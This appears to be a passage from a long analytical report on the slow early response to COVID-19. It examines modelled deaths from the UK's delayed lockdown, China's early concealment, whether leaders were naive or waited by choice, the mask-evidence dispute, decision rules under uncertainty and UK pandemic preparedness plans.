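Other critics went further than the regulator. The researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson said the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. That criticism is fair to make of the executive summary, but less so of the full report. Much of the public will have seen only the confident version. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, for example, reported that the week's delay "led to 23,000 more deaths" in England.

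### Would people have changed their behaviour anyway?

Arnold and colleagues attributed the changes in growth to government policy, and Knock and colleagues tied changes in transmission to policy dates. But people also stay at home because they are frightened. England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March, so an appeal on 9 March to avoid other people might have persuaded fewer people than the same appeal a week later. If so, the models overestimate the benefit of earlier action.

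*Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* tries to separate the effects of voluntary change from those of government orders in 13 countries. Spain had 23,467 deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic. The study estimates that a closure two weeks earlier would have reduced this to 3,487, and that equally early voluntary change without a closure would have reduced it to 11,430. By these estimates, early voluntary change alone would have prevented about 60% as many deaths as the early closure. Sweden, with mostly voluntary measures, had 3,271 deaths over the same length of time, compared with an estimated 1,494 under a closure.

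*Estimating time-dependent contact*, a modelling study of the island of Ireland, found that earlier lockdowns would in most cases have substantially reduced hospital admissions. The result was inconclusive for starting the second lockdown a week earlier. Contacts had already been falling before that lockdown began, and orders may add little when people are already keeping apart.

These results are evidence against crediting every avoided death to a legal order, but they do not justify the delay. People can only react to a danger they know about, and in February the UK's testing had not revealed how far the virus had spread.

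Hallett suggested that a lockdown might "conceivably" have been unnecessary if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner. She argues that governments could have avoided one by acting early but had lost that chance by mid-March. Her regret that the lockdown came late is therefore compatible with her statement that she does not advocate lockdowns, though Paton (2025), an economist who thinks the lockdowns were disastrous, saw a contradiction between the two.

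The voluntary measures probably could not have stopped the epidemic from growing. Cases were still rising by about 6% a day under them, doubling every 12 days, and Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. Starting the same measures earlier would have given the government more time, but it would still have needed another way to stop the growth. With fewer cases, contact tracing might have been enough, if the UK had built a large enough system. The government also had only a week to judge the voluntary measures before it ordered people to stay at home, and Hallett noted that an earlier start would have left time to see whether they were working.

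### Were the deaths avoided or postponed?

The counts for England stop in June or July 2020, so they leave out the effect of a smaller first wave on the second. People who escaped infection in spring could still catch the virus in autumn. Knock and colleagues acknowledged that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which the government could have avoided by bringing its autumn measures forward too.

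They estimate that R was about 0.88 during England's second lockdown, in November, but would have been about 1.05 at the same level of contact without the immunity people had gained in the first wave. The epidemic would then have kept growing slowly. Some of the 23,000 might therefore have died later in the year unless the autumn restrictions had been earlier or stricter.

Even so, delaying an infection improved a person's chance of surviving it. Knock and colleagues estimated that the share of infections that were fatal fell from 1.00% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% by its end, probably because hospitals were less crowded and doctors had learned how to treat the disease. Vaccination began in December, so someone who avoided the virus in March might have been vaccinated before being exposed to it.

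### Acting late and acting on wrong beliefs

All these models take the measures that governments used and change the date. This does not require knowing how the virus spreads, because staying at home reduces infection by every route, whether or not the infected person has symptoms. For the same reason, the models cannot show what a government would have gained by understanding the virus better.

In England, this gap matters most in care homes, which accounted for an estimated 28% of COVID-19 deaths by 1 August. Infections among residents kept rising after the lockdown began, peaking on 31 March in London and as late as 20 April in the east of England. Knock and colleagues found that halving residents' contact with the general population would not have markedly reduced deaths, since staff cannot care for residents from a distance.

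Regularly testing staff who felt well, and testing every patient discharged from hospital to a care home, might have done more. Both measures would have followed from accepting early that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The modellers simulated neither, and in March the UK might not have had enough tests for them. The number of deaths this mistake caused is therefore unknown. The number of deaths among people who kept their distance indoors but left the windows shut is also unknown.

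The two costs also cannot simply be added together, because the testing rules that helped to hide local spread also made ministers slower to act. To the extent that wrong beliefs caused the delay, they already account for part of the 23,000. A government that had understood the virus in February might also have chosen narrower measures, as Taiwan did when it quarantined travellers who felt well. In that case, the misunderstanding led to months of restrictions as well as deaths.

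## Was it naivety, or were there other causes?

A government can respond late because it misunderstands a virus, or because it understands the virus but prefers to wait. Naivety explains some of the failures of early 2020 well, especially the reliance on isolating sick people. It explains much less of what happened in Wuhan in January, and only part of why most governments did so little in February.

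### Testing the naivety account

If institutions failed mainly because their experience did not cover the new virus, we would expect their responses to have suited some other disease and their mistakes to have lasted for a while after contrary evidence appeared. We would also expect institutions that had faced a similar threat to have reacted faster.

The early responses often suited a different disease. British planners had prepared for influenza, and many health agencies assumed from their experience of SARS that people without symptoms did not spread the virus. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), an Associated Press investigation, describes two teams of experts whom Beijing sent to Wuhan in early January. They looked for patients with severe pneumonia who had visited the Huanan Seafood Market. This search would have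 suited a disease that people caught mainly from animals, but it missed mild cases and people who had caught the virus elsewhere. Experience seems to have made Xu Jianguo, who led the first team, overconfident. He cited China's "many years of disease control" as a reason why the virus could not spread widely during the New Year holiday.

Reliance on plans for earlier diseases explains the inaction of February less well. According to *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, only a minority of countries began comprehensive measures after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. A government following a SARS plan would have spent February tracing and quarantining contacts. The UK's influenza plan explains more of the inaction, since it was based on the view that containment was almost impossible, but officials who expect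 a wave of illness still have plenty to prepare.

WHO also held on to mistaken positions after evidence had contradicted them. It took two months to report presymptomatic transmission after the first Munich paper, and more than a year and a half to say plainly that the virus was airborne. These delays are weak evidence of naivety, though, because an agency that is embarrassed or short of masks will also be slow to change its advice.

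Experience seems to have sped up reactions, since governments of countries with SARS deaths responded more sharply to rising COVID-19 cases. But the Independent Panel, which reviewed the responses of 28 countries, also found that countries with experience of Ebola used it to set up coordination and mobilise extra staff quickly. Ebola is a very different disease, so on a strict version of the naivety account, that experience should have helped little. These countries had learned how to organise a response, which is useful whatever the pathogen.

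The naivety theory is hardest to apply to Wuhan. Yang (2026), a political scientist at the University of Chicago, points out that China had built a national disease-reporting system to bypass bureaucratic delays. Wuhan itself had leading hospitals and scientists who had long studied coronaviruses, and few cities had experience more relevant to the new virus.

The next table sorts the main failures by the three levels of naivety.

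| Failure | Level | Does naivety explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teams in Wuhan see no clear sign of spread between people | Threat not recognised | Partly; local officials also obstructed doctors who tried to report cases |
| Testing rules based on travel hide local spread | Threat not recognised | Partly; tests were also scarce |
| Agencies rely on isolating people with symptoms | Wrong response | Well |
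| Hospitals guard against droplets more than aerosols | Wrong response | Well at first, poorly after July 2020 |
| Most governments do little in February | Response too weak | Partly; waiting also seemed cheaper |
| Wales imposes a short lockdown too late in autumn | Response too weak | Poorly; the virus was no longer new |

Naivety best explains the wrong responses. Few governments outside China can have failed to recognise that a new disease existed, because WHO had told them so by 9 January. But governments missed how far it had already spread.

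### What officials in China knew

Scientists in China identified the virus quickly. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press article in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that a private company had assembled most of the virus's genome by 27 December, noticed the resemblance to SARS and alerted Wuhan officials. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the virus by 2 January. That day, national television reported that eight doctors had been punished for "rumor-mongering".

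The National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, then barred laboratories from publishing anything about the virus without permission. It later said it wanted to prevent an accidental release and to get consistent results from four state laboratories. Zhang Yongzhen, whose team in Shanghai had decoded the genome by 5 January, warned the commission that the virus was probably infectious. He published the sequence on 11 January without waiting for the authorities, and the state laboratories followed a day later. Scientists in Thailand had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), health officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of one scientist who sequenced the virus as early as 6 January.

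For almost two weeks from 5 January, China's national disease agency registered no new cases, although hundreds of patients appeared in hospitals around the country. Officials confirmed a case only if the patient tested positive and a laboratory in Beijing had sequenced a sample. It is uncertain whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. Once national officials eased the criteria, Wuhan reported four cases on 17 January and 136 on 19 January.

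The clearest evidence against naivety dates from 14 January. Ma Xiaowei, the head of China's National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. According to a memo of the meeting, spread between people was possible and all localities had to prepare for a pandemic. The next day the national disease agency began its highest-level emergency response, while the head of its emergency centre told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. The government did not warn the public until 20 January.

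Chinese data compiled later indicate that the outbreak grew by 100 to 200 times between 2 and 30 January. Taking 150 as a middle value, the doubling time was

28 / log₂(150) ≈ 3.9 days,

so the outbreak would have grown almost threefold during the six days of silence. An earlier warning would have prevented only part of that growth. Ray Yip, who once ran the US CDC's office in China, thought the delay reasonable because officials were already taking the right steps in private.

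Concealment and ignorance are hard to separate in China's early response. Dali Yang's 2024 book *Wuhan* blames a combination of the state's political structure, bureaucratic process and cognitive biases, according to a review by Ran. Local officials had reason to fear reporting bad news, and leaders in Beijing seem to have grasped the danger only when Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January 2020. An institution's leaders may therefore be naive about a threat because their subordinates are afraid to report it.

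The secrecy kept outsiders ignorant too. WHO's senior official in China complained privately that the authorities were giving his office information 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. In public, WHO praised China's openness, probably to get more information. The Independent Panel still thought WHO could have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people. *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (UN News, 2021) summarises an earlier progress report in which the panel judged that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January.

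China has still not released some of the evidence about the virus's origin. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), written by an advisory group of scientists, found that most of the available published evidence supports an animal origin. The group could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident because it had not received the information it needed. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of work and safety conditions in its laboratories (WHO, 2025). WHO was still waiting in March 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026).

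The early sequences might help show when the virus began spreading, and so how long officials had to notice it. Refusing to share them years later is hard to attribute to naivety. But we cannot infer from the refusal why officials hesitated in January 2020, since they may have had new reasons for secrecy once the pandemic had killed millions.

Concealment explains the missing cases and the gap between private and public statements much better than naivety does, but it explains little of what other governments did after 20 January. By the end of January, China had reported more than 20,000 confirmed or suspected cases and 170 deaths, and the United States still had weeks to prepare.

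### Did leaders understand the danger and wait?

The Independent Panel gave two reasons for the lost month of February 2020, and only the first is naivety. The first was that most countries did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and the second was that "wait and see" seemed less costly than acting.

Many governments acted only in March, when their hospitals had begun to fill. Their leaders may have feared the effects of restrictions and waited until voters could see the need for them, or they may not have understood the threat until they saw the hospitals filling. Both explanations fit the timing, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

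Leaders' private statements are more revealing. In a recorded interview on 7 February, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even severe flu. In March he told him that he had wanted to play it down to avoid a panic. At least in his case, public reassurance did not come from ignorance of the danger. In China, Ma's memo made social stability a priority in the weeks before the year's two biggest political meetings. Daniel Mattingly, a scholar of Chinese politics at Yale, guessed that leaders wanted to wait and see.

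The UK looks different. Hallett found that all four of its governments underestimated the threat, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was prepared. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, notes that the prime minister did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March. These leaders misjudged their country's preparedness as well as the virus, and their belief that it had a good plan gave them less reason to question the plan's assumptions.

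Fear of the consequences of acting explains public reassurance and inaction better than naivety does, at least where private records show that officials were alarmed. It is a poor explanation for mistakes that officials could have corrected with little disruption, such as telling people without symptoms that they could not be contagious.

### Two false alarms

Health officials also had reason to fear overreacting. In 1976 a swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Doctors linked the vaccine to rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The government halted the programme that December, and the CDC's director lost his job a few weeks later.

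The 2009 swine flu became a pandemic, but a much milder one than governments had feared. Several European countries had bought far more vaccine than their people wanted. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, accused WHO and national authorities of wasting money and causing unjustified fear.

These episodes resemble the over-response that Carthey and Banks described in prey. An official who has seen colleagues lose their reputations this way may wait for more certainty next time. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, said of China's six days of silence that a premature alarm can damage officials' credibility, "like crying wolf", and make it harder to mobilise the public later.

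The memory of false alarms could explain why officials who understood the danger still hesitated to warn people, but there is little direct evidence that it did in 2020. It also does not explain why South Korea and Taiwan moved faster than other countries, because the 2009 influenza pandemic reached them too. And it overlaps with naivety, since a mild pandemic could lead officials to underestimate a worse virus.

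### Shortages

In early February, WHO's Director-General warned of four- to six-month delays in supplies of masks and protective suits. By March, manufacturers were falling about 40% short of the need, according to the Independent Panel. Governments had run down the stockpiles they built after the 2009 pandemic, and by April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies.

Shortages explain the rationing of respirators and tests better than naivety does. But a government that understands the danger should respond to a shortage by ordering supplies sooner, as South Korea did with test kits, so some of the scarcity resulted from the slow response. Shortages also cannot explain why agencies told people untrue things, because an agency can admit that masks would help and that it does not have enough.

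### How clear were the signs at the time?

Everyone who judges these decisions now knows how the epidemic turned out. The Independent Panel acknowledged that its judgements benefited from hindsight. Hallett said that for the UK's leaders there was "often no right answer or good outcome", according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Those leaders also had little data at the start.

Hindsight can make warning signs seem more reliable than they were. Suppose that one in every 100 worrying outbreaks becomes a pandemic, and that the same alarming signs appear in that outbreak and in ten of the other 99. An outbreak with these signs then has only a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of becoming a pandemic, so an official who expects it to fade will usually be right. After a pandemic, investigators examine the outbreak that caused it and may forget the ten false alarms. The example does not settle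 whether a 9% chance is enough to justify action.

Harsh judgements about early and middle January can fairly be criticised as relying on hindsight, since even WHO's Emergency Committee was still divided on 23 January. That objection is weaker for February. On 30 January the same committee said it was still possible to interrupt the spread if countries took strong measures to find and isolate cases, trace contacts and promote distancing. A handful of countries, also without the benefit of hindsight, had begun comprehensive measures before they had confirmed a single case.

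### Did governments abandon good plans?

Some critics think governments should have kept to their old plans. In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), the Princeton political scientists Macedo and Lee argue that pre-pandemic planners had been right to doubt measures such as lockdowns, and that governments discarded this work without good reason. If they are right, the main failure of 2020 was abandoning sound plans rather than relying on outdated ones.

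Their argument begins with reports from before 2020, which rated the evidence for many of these measures as very weak. According to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one report advised against contact tracing, quarantine of exposed people, border closures, and entry and exit screening under any circumstances. Planners had also predicted that politicians would be tempted to use such measures to show they were in charge. They urged officials to tell the public frankly that the benefits were uncertain despite the certain costs.

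Lee told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2025) that governments panicked, followed Wuhan's example and never properly weighed risks against benefits. Her book with Macedo, as Tocqueville 21's *ABC Interview* (2025) describes it, argues that a "laptop class" that could work comfortably from home imposed restrictions whose burdens fell on other people, especially the young.

The book also asks whether officials treated dissenters fairly. The best-known dispute followed the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which three scientists proposed protecting the most vulnerable people while others returned to normal life. Francis Collins, who ran the US National Institutes of Health, privately called for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal.

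Macedo and Lee finish by comparing the 50 US states, and find that death rates were no lower under lockdown, other things being equal. The Conservative's *In Covid's Wake*, a sympathetic review, concludes that lockdowns saved few if any lives. The economist Henderson, who reviewed the book for the libertarian Cato Institute, agreed with it. He cited the epidemiologist D. A. Henderson (no relation), who had believed that such measures would do little to stop a virus and great harm to health, livelihoods and children. An academic review, also titled *In Covid's Wake*, is more cautious and says there is still no clear consensus on the overall effects.

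Much of the earlier advice concerned influenza, which weakens the argument. The four measures that Macedo and Lee list match WHO's 2019 guidance on influenza pandemics, and D. A. Henderson's best-known paper on the subject, from 2006, was also about influenza. Treating the old advice as sound for a coronavirus assumes that the two diseases are alike in the respect that matters. Contact tracing, for example, was more likely to work against COVID-19 than against influenza, which spreads faster. Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand used several of the measures on the list and had few deaths in the first year, although geography and luck helped them.

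Some pandemic plans written before COVID-19 allowed for restrictions. In 2007 the CDC recommended closing schools for up to 12 weeks in the most severe influenza pandemics.

The comparison between states has a different problem, because places with worse epidemics may impose stricter measures. For example, a lockdown might halve one state's deaths from 200 to 100 per 100,000 people, while a state with a milder epidemic loses 100 per 100,000 without a lockdown. Their death rates would be identical, so the comparison would miss the lockdown's effect. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only if it accounts for how bad each epidemic would otherwise have been, which nobody can observe directly. Most states also issued stay-at-home orders within about three weeks of one another in spring 2020, so comparing strictness over the following months provides little evidence about the value of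 acting early.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to impose the lockdown of 23 March, The Doctor reports. It found that they had received "clear and compelling advice" to do so, and that without the lockdown the growth in infections would have led to an unacceptable loss of life. The inquiry also found that lockdowns had saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do.

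Both sides think governments resorted to lockdowns without having properly prepared for them. The inquiry blames plans that included no means of stopping a virus, while Macedo and Lee blame leaders for dropping the plans. Macedo and Lee argue persuasively that governments did not seriously weigh the harms of restrictions, though their case is probably stronger for restrictions that lasted many months than for the first weeks. Their concern about the treatment of dissent also applies beyond lockdowns, for instance to WHO's dismissal of airborne spread as misinformation.

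### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Private records are the best evidence of whether an institution was naive. If it was, its internal papers should contain the same mistakes as its public statements. Private alarm behind calm public statements, as in China on 15 January, suggests concealment or fear of the consequences. Minutes are more useful than speeches, especially if they record which alternatives officials considered and why they rejected them.

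An official who privately knows better can still correct a mistake when doing so has no drawbacks, so a mistake that persists under those conditions probably reflects a real belief, or at least a reluctance to admit error. If shortages explain the advice, it should change when supplies recover. Researchers could test this by comparing the dates on which British hospitals restocked respirators with the dates on which the guidance changed.

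Testing the effect of false alarms would require comparing countries. A model like the one in the study of SARS's "imprint" could include whether a government had faced heavy criticism over swine flu in 2009. If fear of blame mattered, those governments should have reacted less sharply than others with similar wealth and experience of SARS. To test for hindsight bias, researchers could give experts the early reports of many past outbreaks, with names and outcomes removed, and ask which outbreaks warranted action.

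To examine the dispute over the old plans, researchers should compare places at the same stage of their epidemics rather than on the same calendar date, because a measure that starts on 16 March may be early in one town and late in another. They should also count the harms that concern Macedo and Lee, including lost schooling, and assess tracing and quarantine separately from stay-at-home orders.

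Later testimony is less reliable than any of this evidence. Wang Guangfa led the second expert team in Wuhan, which found no clear sign in January that the virus spread between people. In March he wrote that he had always suspected it did. He may have kept quiet in January or misremembered in March, and only something he wrote at the time could show which.

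## How should an institution act before it knows what kind of threat it faces?

In early 2020 officials had to choose measures before they knew how the virus spread or how much harm it would do. Decision theory recommends acting when the probability of the threat, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, exceeds the loss that acting would cause. A measure with small downsides can therefore be worthwhile even against an unlikely threat. Many health authorities instead waited for proof that a measure worked, most conspicuously when they advised the public on masks.

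### The rule, with an example

Let p be the probability of the threat, L the loss that the measure would avoid and C its cost. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

L includes only the harm that the measure would prevent, which may be a small part of the total.

The figures in this example are invented. An outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming a severe epidemic. Giving everyone cloth masks would cost £100 million and avoid £5 billion of harm if the epidemic came. The masks are worth buying because the chance of an epidemic is above the 2% threshold at which they justify their cost. Closing the border and quarantining arrivals would cost £10 billion and avoid £40 billion of harm if the epidemic came. The threshold for these measures is 25%, so at a 10% chance they are not worth the cost.

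But the government may be able to change its decision later. Suppose a survey will show within two weeks whether the epidemic is coming. If the government waits for the result and the epidemic is coming, the virus will have spread further and the border measures will avoid only £20 billion in losses. If it starts now and the survey shows that the epidemic isn't coming, it can cancel the measures after spending £1 billion.

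| Choice | Expected gain | If p is 10% | If p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 40p − 10 | −£6 billion | £10 billion |
| Wait for the survey | p(20 − 10) | £1 billion | £5 billion |
| Start now, cancel if unnecessary | p(40 − 10) − (1 − p) | £2.1 billion | £14.5 billion |

If the government can cancel, starting now is better than waiting whenever p is above about 5%. If it can't, it should wait unless p is above 33%. Whether it can cancel makes a bigger difference here than any plausible argument about the exact probability.

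Waiting is the best choice if the threat does not grow in the meantime, because the government loses nothing by learning more before it acts. It is a bad choice if nobody is collecting information about the threat. The UK waited through February 2020 while its testing could not show how far the virus had spread.

The rule can't correct a false belief. An official who was sure that only sick people spread the virus would have put the benefit of masks for healthy people close to zero. But the rule does show how sure the official needed to be to reject masks. In this example, once the epidemic had arrived, masks would have been worth buying if there was more than a 2% chance that they worked.

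### What officials said about masks

In February 2020 many people in East Asia were already wearing masks, while health authorities in Europe and North America were telling the public not to. On 29 February Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, tweeted that people should stop buying masks. He said they were not effective for the general public, but also that health workers needed them.

The CDC changed its advice on 4 April and recommended that everyone wear a cloth face covering in public, because people could spread the virus without feeling sick. The Czech Republic also backed public masking, while WHO and Public Health England did not, according to an editorial in the BMJ, a medical journal. WHO's guidance of 6 April recommended masks only for people with symptoms and reserved the rest for health workers. In June, WHO began advising governments to encourage fabric masks where the virus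 was widespread and people could not keep their distance.

WHO had been more open to public masking before the pandemic. *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) points out that WHO's 2019 influenza guidance accepted it in severe pandemics, since even partial protection could have a major effect on transmission. On masks, following that guidance would have served WHO better than its first advice on COVID-19 did.

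No randomised trial had yet tested masks against COVID-19. One review pooled ten influenza trials and estimated that masks reduced infections by 22%, but the interval around that estimate ran from a 49% reduction to a 20% increase. A second review covered 31 studies, including 12 randomised trials, and found small reductions that were not statistically significant. It concluded that the evidence was too weak to support widespread use and that better trials were needed.

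### The argument for precaution

Greenhalgh and colleagues wanted governments to recommend masks anyway. They appealed to the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious threat before the evidence is complete. They answered four objections:

1. To the objection that there was little evidence for masks, they replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.
2. Trial participants had often worn masks badly or not at all. But those people were volunteers during influenza outbreaks, and the public might take more care in a deadly pandemic.
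3. Masks might make people feel safe and neglect other precautions. Again, nobody knew whether findings from the influenza trials applied to COVID-19.
4. Health workers needed the masks more. This was a reason to manufacture more of them, and people could wear cloth in the meantime.

They also cited indirect evidence. Surgical masks seemed to block aerosols in laboratory experiments, and as many as half of infections might come from people who did not yet have symptoms.

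Some advocates of masks compared them to parachutes, which people use without a randomised trial. The comparison is weak because a parachute makes such a large difference that a trial would be pointless, whereas any benefit from masks was likely to be modest, and modest effects need trials. Robling (2020), in *Variable uptake of face masks could reinforce health inequalities*, added that even parachutes require quality control and trained users. As his title suggests, he worried that some groups would wear masks more than others.

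The argument is stronger without the parachute analogy. If masks have few downsides, a modest chance of a modest benefit is enough to recommend them. But the claim that there was "little to lose" was also untested, and Greenhalgh and colleagues admitted that masks could give people a false sense of security. They called for urgent research into whether people could learn to use masks properly without abandoning other measures.

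An earlier trial among hospital staff also gave some reason to doubt cloth masks, because those who wore them had the most influenza-like illness. But most of the comparison group wore surgical masks, so the trial could not show whether cloth masks were better than no mask.

### What the trials found

*Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures* (Bundgaard, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of masks against COVID-19, which took place in Denmark in April and May 2020, when few people there wore masks outside hospitals. The researchers recruited 6,024 adults and advised about half to wear surgical masks away from home. After a month, 42 people in the mask group (1.8%) had caught the virus, compared with 53 in the control group (2.1%). The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infection to a 23% increase.

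This makes it unlikely that the advice halved the wearer's risk, but a smaller benefit is possible. The trial could not show whether masks protected other people, which was the CDC's main reason for recommending them. Many participants also did not wear their masks as advised.

A much larger trial in Bangladesh could measure both kinds of protection because it assigned whole villages to a mask programme or a control group (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*). The programme included free masks, local role models and reminders to people who went without. Johns Hopkins' *The Impact of Community Masking on COVID-19*, a review of the preprint, reports that mask use rose from 13% to 42% and that symptomatic infections fell by about 10%. The benefit was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth masks.

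People in the mask villages kept their distance as much as before. Stanford Medicine (2021) notes that this contradicts WHO's worry, early in the pandemic, that masks would give people a false sense of security. The infection result is less certain, because villagers knew whether they were in the programme and the team tested only people who reported symptoms. If the programme made people less likely to report a cough, it would have appeared to prevent more infections than it did.

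A 10% cut in transmission, though small, would have been just enough to bring R below 1 in the earlier example of perfect isolation. But masks alone were unlikely to be enough. *Face masks and COVID-19*, a review from December 2020, points out that Hong Kong had several epidemics despite near-universal masking, with most large clusters in places where people took masks off or did not wear them.

### The dispute over the Cochrane review

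In January 2023 Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. The review covered 78 trials with 610,872 participants, and all but six predated the pandemic, according to Healio's *What a major review does and does not tell us about masks* (2023). It concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to confirmed infections. Tom Jefferson, the review's lead author, said in an interview that there was "just no evidence that they make any difference".

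Many commentators took the Cochrane review's findings to mean that masks do not work. In Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023), editor-in-chief Karla Soares-Weiser called that reading inaccurate and misleading. She said the review had examined programmes that promoted masks and that the results were inconclusive. In the most heavily weighted community trial, only 42.3% of people in the mask group wore masks, compared with 13.3% of the control group.

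Jefferson's supporters also objected. Sensible Medicine's *The Cochrane Mask Fiasco* accuses Cochrane's leaders of interfering with a review whose findings they disliked. Cochrane asked the review team to change the abstract but dropped the request in June 2024 after deciding the changes would not affect the review's scientific integrity.

Soares-Weiser is right about what the trials can show. If most people in the mask group don't wear masks, the trial mainly tests whether a campaign can persuade them to. That is still useful to a government planning a campaign. But the review's wording encouraged the stronger reading, so commentators were not solely to blame for it.

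### Why "no evidence" became "no effect"

Part of the reason is statistical. A result is "not significant" when chance could plausibly explain it, and small trials of useful measures often end this way. At the Danish infection rate, a trial would need about 33,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in infections. Bundgaard and colleagues had less than a fifth of that. Readers who took "no significant reduction" to mean "no reduction" were mistaken, because a trial that small could easily miss a 20% reduction from masks.

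Medical habits also contributed. *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness*, which treats randomised trials as the gold standard, notes that regulators rarely approve a drug without one. This makes sense because drugs can do serious harm and a company can usually run the trial before selling them. Health authorities applied the same default to cloth masks, even though the virus would keep spreading while the trials were run.

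Shortages gave officials another reason to publicly question whether masks worked, because people may be more willing to leave masks for nurses if they think masks would not help them. It is unclear how much this influenced the advice. But once officials had told the public that masks did not work, it was hard to reverse that advice without losing credibility. They could have admitted the uncertainty and suggested cloth masks.

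They could also have recommended masks while testing them, for instance by distributing them to randomly chosen districts first. *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* argues that large mask trials are hard to run, partly because denying masks to a control group raises ethical problems. Smaller questions are easier to test. *The Effectiveness of Free Face Mask Distribution on Use of Face Masks* describes a three-week test in Oslo, in which handing out free masks outside grocery stores increased mask use by six percentage points in a district where over 90% of customers already wore them.

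### Plans that do not depend on naming the disease

In 2020 the UK had not built the systems it needed to act, so better reasoning about evidence would not have been enough. Its new approach is to prepare capabilities it can use against many diseases, such as laboratories, protective equipment and trained staff. DHSC is adapting its plan for respiratory pandemics to four other routes of transmission: oral, blood or sexual, touch, and insects or other carriers. It also intends to finish a draft law by March 2027, so that ministers could choose the powers that suit a particular disease.

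The UK government rehearsed parts of this in Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025, using a scenario that its *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) describes as deliberately unlike previous pandemics. Early findings included a need for clearer decision-making roles, especially for local organisations. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that seventeen local forums had already complained of inconsistent guidance and limited resources after a smaller exercise, Solaris.

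Planning by route is better than planning by disease, but officials can still choose the wrong route, as they did with droplets. Guarding against every plausible route until evidence rules it out, as the Inquiry proposes, would reduce that risk but use more equipment early on. An exercise can test for this mistake only if participants have to work out how the disease spreads.

The UK has allocated about £1 billion to health protection over the current spending period, but that covers far more than these plans. Stockpiles are a continuing expense because equipment expires. DHSC hopes to reduce the waste by using stock in the health service day to day and replacing it.

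### Advisers and assigned critics

Bringing in advisers from more disciplines is comparatively easy, though a larger group may take longer to agree. Japan's expert panel is the most encouraging example from 2020, but it is impossible to tell from this example how much the mix of members contributed. After Pegasus, the UK government promised access to "a broader forum of scientific advisers".

Red teams, which Hallett recommended, require little more than staff time. There is less reason to expect them to work, because colleagues can easily dismiss objections from people whose job is to object. WHO already had critics in July 2020, when 239 scientists supported the open letter on airborne spread, but it had no obligation to answer them. A red team would be more useful if decision-makers had to reply in writing and state what evidence would change their minds.

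### Sampling and triggers

Random sampling finds infections that a case definition would miss, but rarer infections require larger samples. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a random sample of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one infected person. At a hypothetical price of £100 a person, each round would cost £300,000. The UK has already used this method on a large scale, but the Office for National Statistics began testing random households only in late April 2020, after the first wave had peaked. DHSC now plans to keep population studies ready to start, and says Pegasus showed how heavily decisions depend on such data.

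Sampling of this kind requires a test for the disease. For unknown pathogens, the UK is developing metagenomics, in which laboratories sequence all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for one virus. The health service plans to expand its programme from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30, and hopes to detect new diseases in hours instead of days. But the programme tests patients with severe infections, so it could miss a disease that is mild in most people. UKHSA has £1.3 million to look for pathogens in wastewater, which comes from both sick and healthy people.

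So that information leads to action, officials can agree in advance what they will do when a measurement reaches a certain level. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended such triggers for rationing intensive care, based on the strain on hospitals. The Cabinet Office plans to consider transition points between the phases of a pandemic response, according to DHSC. Neither has been tested in a pandemic, and a badly chosen trigger could do harm. In the United States in February 2020, a trigger based on confirmed cases would not have been reached, because the testing criteria hid local spread. A trigger based on random samples would not have depended on those criteria.

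The main drawback of triggers is false alarms. On the invented figures above, suppose the government starts its border measures after 11 alarms and only one is real. It spends £10 billion in total on the ten responses it cancels and another £10 billion on the real epidemic, but avoids £40 billion of harm, for a net gain of £20 billion. The UK government now admits that responding early can mean large responses to outbreaks that never become pandemics. Saying so beforehand may protect officials from the kind of blame that followed the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976.

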